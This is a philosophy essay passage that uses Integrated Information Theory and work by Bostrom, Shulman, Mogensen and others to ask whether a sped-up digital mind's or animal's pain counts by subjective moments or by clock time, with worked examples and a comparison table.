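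IIT fits Duplication better, at least for brains that exist at the same time. Two separate brains contain two complexes that don't overlap, and each specifies a cause–effect structure for itself. For repetitions at different times, the case for Duplication has to rest on Bostrom's arguments, which favour counting all thousand runs.

They don't settle whether the inactive grid has one long experience or billions of identical ones, but Bostrom's discussion of how one mind becomes two offers a hint. He imagines splitting every wire of a conscious computer lengthwise. An imaginary line down the middle of each wire changes nothing, even though the same signal runs on both sides. Two minds appear only when insulation separates the halves, so that each could respond to a different input without affecting the other.

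One could apply a similar test to time. Interfering with the first run of the copy's life would leave the second run unchanged, because the operator resets the system between runs. Interfering with the grid at one update would usually change its state at the next. By this test, the reruns are separate experiences and the grid's successive updates are not, which is how the changes-only total treats them. But the analogy is loose, because the two halves of a wire exist at the same time and two updates don't.

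Bostrom also thinks that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. He considers a computer made of unreliable parts that, by luck, carries out every step of a conscious program correctly. The experience occurs if the parts are nearly reliable, but not if their outputs are pure chance. He finds it implausible that there is a sharp cut-off between these cases and concludes that there could be, say, 0.85 of an experience, which would feel no different from a whole one.

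A total could allow for this by multiplying each term by a quantity q, to give q × v × f(Φ). But within IIT, noise already changes Φ. It also changes the cause–effect structure, and so possibly how the experience feels. Including q as well would risk counting unreliability twice. In his argument, Bostrom also assumes that running the right program is enough for consciousness, which IIT denies.

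## Whether a faster mind's welfare counts for more per second

If a brain and a copy running a thousand times faster are both in pain for one second, the copy's second is a thousand times worse if pain is totaled by moments of experience, and no worse if it is totaled by clock time. IIT gives no reason to prefer either total. Philosophers have debated nearly the same choice without IIT, asking whether a pain is worse because it lasts longer on the clock or because it feels longer. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), a philosophy blog post, calls those who choose the clock "objectivists" and those who choose the feeling "subjectivists".

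### The case for felt time

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky state the subjectivist view as a principle that when the duration of an experience matters in itself, its subjective duration is what counts. The principle concerns differences in how fast a brain's basic operations run, as when an emulated brain runs on a faster computer, rather than a person's impression of how fast time is going. A stimulant can make an afternoon seem longer while those operations run at their usual speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky more or less assert the principle without argument, according to *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics that defends the same view.

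Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the principle to estimate how much well-being a given amount of resources could produce. They expect humanlike digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than people do. If such a mind lives thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, they think its gain from a longer life should be measured in subjective years. Doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, which costs money, but greater speed gives the mind far more life per calendar year. This benefit can go to a mind that already exists, so even people who see no value in creating additional happy minds can count it.

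In a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft argued that welfare can count for more per second in animals with faster experience. He measured an animal's rate of experience by its number of subjective moments per second, and calculated the value of an experience by multiplying its intensity by its felt duration. He put the chance that some animals spend at least half their waking lives at twice the rate of some others at about 70%. He estimated that songbirds and honeybees have two to ten times as many subjective moments per second as humans.

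Rethink Priorities has since used flicker-fusion frequencies to help set its moral weights for animals. If a second of experience counted in proportion to this frequency, a second of a pied flycatcher's pain (146 hertz) would count nearly ten times as much as a leatherback turtle's (15 hertz). Under IIT this inference would be weak, because the frequency may reflect the speed of the eye rather than the speed of experience, and the two animals' moments of experience may differ enormously in Φ.

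Schukraft argues by analogy that the same electric shock may hurt one animal more than another, and what matters morally is how much it hurts, not the strength of the current. He sees no reason to treat duration differently. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who has written the most detailed critique of subjectivism, responds in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* with the example of touching a hot stove. He compares the time your hand is on the metal to the strength of the current. He argues that what matters is how long the burning sensation lasts afterwards, which can be measured in seconds.

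IIT makes the analogy less useful for fast minds. According to Comolatti and colleagues, how long the present feels is part of a cause–effect structure, and the intensity of a pain presumably is too. A uniform speed-up changes neither. If a second of the fast copy's pain is worse, it must be because the second contains more moments, since no single moment feels longer.

Vacchablogga argues more directly that two experiences have the same intrinsic value if what it is like to have one is exactly what it is like to have the other. Ten minutes of pain while time seems to pass twice as fast feels exactly like five minutes of pain at the normal rate, so on this view the two are equally bad. An objectivist will say that the ten minutes contain more pain, just as ten one-minute pains are more pain than five. Vacchablogga replies that more pain is worse only if all else is equal, and here the subjective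 rate differs. This reply answers the objection but doesn't establish the principle, because an objectivist denies that what an experience is like determines its value.

### Simone's life at different speeds

Many people find subjectivism most convincing when they imagine replaying a life. Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, sets out the argument in order to rebut it. Tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. After she dies, engineers use the recordings to simulate her life on a computer. The argument then runs as follows:

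1. Consciousness doesn't depend on what the hardware consists of, and the recordings are detailed enough. Each simulation therefore produces a new person who has Simone's experiences.
2. Changing the clock speed makes a run last anywhere from less than an hour to several decades, but every run carries out the same computation.
3. Every run therefore feels the same from the inside.
4. So every run is worth the same to the person living it, at least as far as the value of a life depends on how it feels.
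5. The runs differ greatly in clock time, so clock time can't be the measure of their pains and pleasures. The best explanation of their equal value is that felt duration is.

Under IIT, the argument fails at the first step if the computer is conventional, because the machine breaks up into small complexes, none of which has Simone's experiences. A subjectivist can repair it by using hardware wired like her brain and speeding up her surroundings by the same factor. *The Subject in Subjective Time* avoids the problem in a similar way, by inviting readers who doubt that a computer could be conscious to imagine a warlock who slows down every process in a living brain. The thesis argues that experience must slow down too, since otherwise someone could experience a conversation before it took place.

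IIT strongly supports the third step of the repaired version, since on that theory a uniform speed-up doesn't change what any state feels like. Mogensen accepts that the fifth step is plausible if the fourth is true, so he disagrees with subjectivists about the fourth.

### Whether racing thoughts make a pain worse

Mogensen also doubts that felt duration could make a pain worse. Felt duration can't be a belief about duration, because someone who is in pain for six minutes and always believes it was five has still had six minutes of pain. He therefore considers two accounts of what the feeling might be.

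Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips use the speed of thought to explain why emergencies can seem to last longer than they do. They hold that people are aware of their own mental activity as well as the events around them, and that an event feels long when more mental activity than usual goes on during it. Mogensen quotes a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour, and for whom the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Arstila and Phillips's account allows thoughts to speed up without any change in eyesight, which fits an experiment in which people in free fall later judged the fall to have been long but could not make out a rapidly changing display any better than usual.

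Mogensen thinks that a pain is no worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts move faster relative to outside events. Racing thoughts could make it worse indirectly, for example by drawing attention to it or adding to a fear that it will grow. But they would do so by making the pain more intense, and the dispute is about duration with intensity held fixed. There is also no natural unit for an amount of thinking. He suggests that comparing amounts of thinking in very different minds could be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

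The account also doesn't suit subjectivists who want every second of a mind sped up a thousandfold to count a thousand times as much, whatever the mind is observing. If Simone's brain and surroundings speed up together, her thoughts keep pace with events as before, and each event feels as long as it did. If only her brain speeds up, her thoughts outrun events and a second feels very long. Events would therefore feel different in length to two equally fast copies, one in a fast virtual world and one watching ours through a camera, even if both went through the same number of states per second.

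### Whether more frames make a pain worse

Carla Merino-Rajme, developing an idea of the nineteenth-century naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer, gives the subjectivist a unit to count. On her account, experience comes in discrete frames, each frame feels like one unit of time, and an event feels longer if the experience of it contains more frames.

Mogensen argues that the frame can't be the basic unit of badness, although more frames of pain may seem obviously worse because each frame is a pain. Some possible minds might have continuous experience. A minute of pain in such a mind would contain no definite number of experiences, or uncountably many, or exactly one. If it contained exactly one, counting experiences would make eight hours of unbroken pain, with unconsciousness before and after, no worse than one second of it. In his view, anyone who counts frames has to explain why dividing a pain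 into more of them makes it worse.

If IIT is true, continuous minds are impossible, not just absent from our world. Its definitions require a finite number of units that change in discrete updates, and its proponents intend it as an account of what experience is. Mogensen's objection would therefore lose the example it depends on, and one could still treat each moment of pain as a unit.

The eight-hour problem can still arise within IIT. If only a change of state counts as a new experience, a complex that stays in one painful state for eight hours has one experience, the same number as a complex that stays in that state for a second. Counting a moment of experience at every update avoids this result.

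The objection also regains its force if theorists rebuild IIT in continuous terms, as Barrett proposes doing with fields. With no moments to count, welfare would have to be an integral over some quantity. Integrating over seconds gives objectivism. Integrating instead over the distance the system travels through its possible states gives the same total at any speed, which suits subjectivists, but a pain that never changed would add nothing to that total.

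Mogensen considers two other reasons why the number of frames might matter. One is that shorter frames could preserve peaks of pain that longer frames average out. This would matter if badness rises faster than intensity, as some philosophers think. If badness equals the square of intensity, a pain that alternates evenly between intensities of 2 and 10 has an average badness of 52, but averaging it into a steady 6 reduces this to 36. However, nobody knows whether longer frames average pain this way, and a steady pain would be no worse in shorter frames.

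The other reason assumes gaps in consciousness. Suppose that each frame of pain lasts *x* milliseconds and that *y* milliseconds of unconsciousness follow it. Pain then fills a share *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time. If a higher frame rate shortens the gaps but not the frames, this share can rise to at most 1, so the pain can become worse by a factor of at most

(*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*.

With 10-millisecond frames and 20-millisecond gaps, pain fills a third of the time at normal speed, so a speed-up can make it at most three times worse per second. For a speed-up to make pain a million times worse per second, pain would have to fill only about a millionth of the time at normal speed. As Mogensen points out, this explanation is an objectivist one, since the pain is worse only because it fills more clock time.

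Under IIT, a continuously conscious brain has no such gaps, because its complex specifies a cause–effect structure at every micro update. *y* is then zero, and the limit is 1. A clocked chip might have gaps. On one reading of the macro-unit rules, the two registers that copy each other at every tick form a single complex only during the last of the ten micro updates in each cycle. That gives *x* = 1 and *y* = 9, so a faster clock could make the pair's experiences fill at most ten times as much of each second. If the micro updates also shortened, as in a uniform speed-up, the experiences would shrink along with the gaps and fill the same share of each second as before.

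A commenter on Mogensen's post raises the possibility that frames have no length, in which case their lengths would add up to zero however many there were. The commenter suggests counting frames instead, so that twice as many would mean twice as much pain. Mogensen takes the objection seriously and wants to think about it further. He suggests that it may be part of a general puzzle about things that have zero size without being nothing, such as possible events with a probability of zero.

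### One second of pain and two seconds

The simulation argument's move from its third step to its fourth requires the premise that experiences are equally good or bad if their subjects can't tell them apart. Mogensen asks what this means for experiences that take time. We have to pair each time in one life with a time in the other, then ask whether the subject could notice a difference.

If we pair times by the clock, Simone's runs are easy to tell apart, because ten minutes into a forty-minute run she is already a quarter of the way through her life. Pairing them by felt time gives the subjectivist's answer, but it assumes that felt time is the relevant kind. A more neutral definition requires only that there be some one-to-one pairing in which the two times in each pair are the same for the subject.

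Mogensen gives a counterexample to the premise under this definition. A mind with a memory of only a few milliseconds comes into existence, feels a constant pain for one second, and ceases to exist. In another case, the same mind feels the same pain for two seconds. We can pair each time *t* in the shorter pain with the time 2*t* in the longer one. The two times in each pair are alike for the subject, yet the two-second pain seems clearly worse.

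This pairing works because a continuous interval of one second contains as many instants as an interval of two. In IIT the number of moments is finite. If the mind has a new moment at every one-millisecond update, the pains contain 1,000 and 2,000 moments, and any pairing leaves 1,000 of them over. Someone who counts updates can therefore keep the premise and still agree that two seconds of pain are worse than one. (If only changes count, each pain is a single moment, and the counterexample stands.)

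A better test for IIT is a two-second pain in a mind that runs at half speed. Its 1,000 moments exactly match those of the one-second pain, but each lasts twice as long. It is much less obvious that this pain is worse.

Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, uses similar pairings to challenge the subjectivist in a different way. He begins with a choice between two equally intense pains that each last an hour. Before one of them, someone doubles the speed of all the processing in your brain, so that the hour will be subjectively just like two. Lee thinks it is common sense to choose the pain without the speedup, but he doubts that anything in the experiences themselves could justify this preference.

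He bases this on a view of temporal experience that resembles IIT's. On this view, one experience can present a whole stretch of time, such as several notes of a melody, without being made up of shorter experiences. The stream of consciousness is a series of these "atoms". Each atom can present events as long or short, but the series as a whole has no felt duration.

Lee then imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly, for whom time passes at different rates. Both are in pain for five minutes, and the pain is equally intense for both at every instant, so Lee concludes that their pains don't differ in themselves in any relevant way. He uses the same reasoning to match five minutes of steady pain with fifteen, by pairing each time *t* in the shorter pain with 3*t* in the longer one. The sufferers' later impressions of how long the pain lasted may differ, but they aren't what made it terrible.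 Lee accepts that it may then be hard to define an amount of pain over time, which is a problem for almost every theory of welfare.

Counting moments would help, because if Slowly's brain is a copy of Quickly's that runs twice as fast, his five minutes contain twice as many moments. Lee could reply that neither of them feels this number, since no moment contains a record of how many came before it. The same is true in IIT, but a number can matter without being felt. A person with amnesia who has a headache on Monday and another on Tuesday has had two headaches. Lee's argument does rule out describing the extra moments as an additional feeling of length.

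### Identical computation and identical structure

Another argument for the fourth step is that every run of Simone's life carries out the same computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, passes through a sequence of configurations, and the model doesn't specify how long it stays in each. If the mind is a computation of this sort, elapsed time should make no difference to the value of a life.

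Mogensen thinks this mistakes a limitation of the model for a fact about minds. Conscious experience takes place in time, so a model that leaves out time is incomplete. Even defenders of the computational theory of mind add assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation.

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter tried to save the argument by leaving out computation. Two identical brains go through the same physical events, but in one of them signals travel twice as fast and the time between firings is half as long. The commenter thinks that any plausible theory should give the two brains' experiences the same hedonic value over their respective intervals. (If welfare consists in satisfying preferences, the commenter adds, speed may hardly matter, since thinking twice as fast doesn't double the importance of a wish to marry or to have children.)

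Mogensen answered that his objection applies to any model that lists a system's states but omits how long they last. When the commenter asked what such a model fails to explain, Mogensen replied that experience unfolds in time. He said he was arguing only that the argument he had criticized was a bad reason to think the two brains' experiences equal in value, not that their values differ.

If IIT is true, there is a better reason to think that the two brains have the same experiences. A transition probability matrix, like a Turing machine, doesn't specify how many seconds each step takes. Computer scientists leave time out to simplify, but IIT's proponents hold that the structure specified by one state is the entire experience. Someone who accepts IIT therefore can't object that this structure omits a felt quality that depends on seconds. Mogensen could still say that describing each experience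 doesn't completely describe a life, because it leaves out how long each experience lasts. IIT's formulas don't determine whether that duration has any value.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* distinguishes the container view, on which well-being is an amount of something valuable that happens to be located in a person, from the subject view, on which well-being is valuable only because it is valuable to someone. The thesis favours the subject view and identifies subjective time with the rate of thinking relative to outside events. On this account, changing that rate changes how much well-being there is for a given amount of subject. This proposal is hard to state in IIT's terms because the theory has no stream of thought separate from the stream of feeling, so one can't be measured against the other. A complex has its whole experience, including its thoughts, in each state. The nearest equivalent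 would be to measure the subject by the number of states it goes through, which again means counting moments.

### What the value of a moment depends on

For someone who accepts IIT, the disagreement between subjectivists and objectivists is about whether a moment's value depends only on its structure or also on how long it lasts. The fast copy and the original have matching moments with identical structures, but the original's last a thousand times longer. Summing moments regardless of length assumes that only structure matters, while integrating over seconds assumes that duration matters too.

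The first answer, that only structure matters, looks doubtful for a very slow brain. Suppose a person were slowed down so much that one painful moment, which would normally last 30 milliseconds, lasted an hour. If only structure matters, the hour is no worse than the 30 milliseconds, and a bystander who cut it short would spare the person nothing, because the moment would already have occurred. It is hard to believe that the bystander would have no reason to end the hour sooner.

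But the second answer, that length matters, has the odd consequence that this hour-long moment is 120,000 times worse than a shorter one the person couldn't tell apart from it. The person doesn't feel the hour drag and can't think "it still hurts", because a new thought would require a new moment.

Everyday experience does little to settle whether welfare should be counted by clock time or by number of moments. People's brains run at roughly the same speed, so a pain that lasts twice as long also contains about twice as many moments, and the belief that longer pains are worse fits both answers. A compromise might weight each moment by the square root of its length. A thousandfold speed-up would then make a second of pain about 32 times worse and divide the value of a whole life with the same number of moments by about 32. But this weighting requires knowing where one moment ends and the next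 begins, because two moments of 15 milliseconds would count for more than one of 30.

IIT's principle of maximal existence selects which system exists by ranking systems by φ_s, regardless of duration. It doesn't determine what is good or bad for that system, so it doesn't support the view that welfare depends on structure alone. One could accept the principle and still think that a bad state is worse if it lasts longer.

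If physics fixed the length of a micro update and every micro update brought a new experience, totals counted per moment would be proportional to totals counted by clock time, so the choice between them would not matter. A second of the fast copy's pain would then be no worse than a second of the original's, even on the view that only structure matters.

### Whose pain to relieve first

If moments do shorten in proportion to speed, the two answers disagree about the original and its thousandfold copy in each of these cases:

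| Comparison | If only structure matters | If value is also proportional to length |
|---|---|---|
| One second of matching pain for each | The copy's second is 1,000 times worse | Equally bad |
| The same burn, lasting 2,000 moments for each | Equally bad | The original's burn is 1,000 times worse |
| One extra happy day for each | The copy gains 1,000 times as much | Equal gains |
| The whole of a good life, 80 years or 29 days | Equally good | The original's life is 1,000 times better |

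Suppose the original and the copy are both in pain that will continue until a helper treats it, and each treatment takes ten seconds. Waiting for the other to be treated would give the original about 333 more moments of pain, and the copy about 333,000. If a moment's value depends only on its structure, the helper should treat the copy first. If its value is also proportional to its length, the order makes no difference.

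Even if only structure matters, the original should sometimes have priority over the copy. A burn that hurts the original for a minute hurts the copy for 0.06 seconds, so the copy's pain is over before anyone can help, and the helper should go to the original. The copy has the stronger claim to help only when its pain depends on something slow in the outside world, such as a fault that a human engineer has to repair.

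Slowing a patient's brain could also relieve pain. If an operation takes an hour and hurts throughout, running the brain at half speed would halve the number of painful moments. This would be as good as halving the length of the operation if a moment's value depends only on its structure, but it would not help if that value is also proportional to the moment's duration. If the pain instead fades after a fixed number of brain states, halving the brain's speed would leave the total pain unchanged on the first view and double it on the second.

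For someone unsure which answer is right, even a low probability that only structure matters may make a large difference. Mogensen gives a probability of 10–30% to the claim about animals that Schukraft put at about 70%, and recommends giving significantly less weight to fast digital minds. If the probability that only structure matters is 20%, and one second of the original's pain has a value of 1 on both views, then a second of the copy's pain has an expected value of 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1 = 200.8.

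That result depends on the choice of unit. If one second of the copy's pain has a value of 1 on both views, a second of the original's has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 1, or about 0.8. The copy's second is then only 1.25 times as bad. The same probabilities can therefore give the copy's pain far more weight than the original's, or only slightly more, so averaging the two views requires a reason to choose one way of comparing their units over the other.

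### A short fast life and a long slow one

The original's 80 years and the copy's 29 days contain the same moments in the same order. If only structure matters, someone choosing which life to create would have no reason, as far as feelings go, to prefer the longer one. A subjectivist about Simone would agree. If value is also proportional to length, the copy has 99.9% less welfare than the original, although neither could detect the difference by introspection.

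The choice also affects how a happy digital mind should spend its money. If doubling the speed takes about twice the hardware, as Shulman and Bostrom assume, a fixed budget buys roughly the same number of moments at any moderate speed. If only structure matters, the mind can run at whichever speed is convenient. If value is also proportional to length, running at half speed doubles the total welfare, because each moment lasts twice as long. The mind would then do best to slow down until the other costs of keeping it running became significant.

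The advice is reversed for a miserable life. If engineers had to replay the worst day of Simone's life and value were proportional to length, running the day a thousand times faster would make it a thousand times less bad, though it would feel exactly the same to her. If only structure matters, the speed would make no difference, and they could spare her pain only by leaving out some of the moments or changing what they contain.
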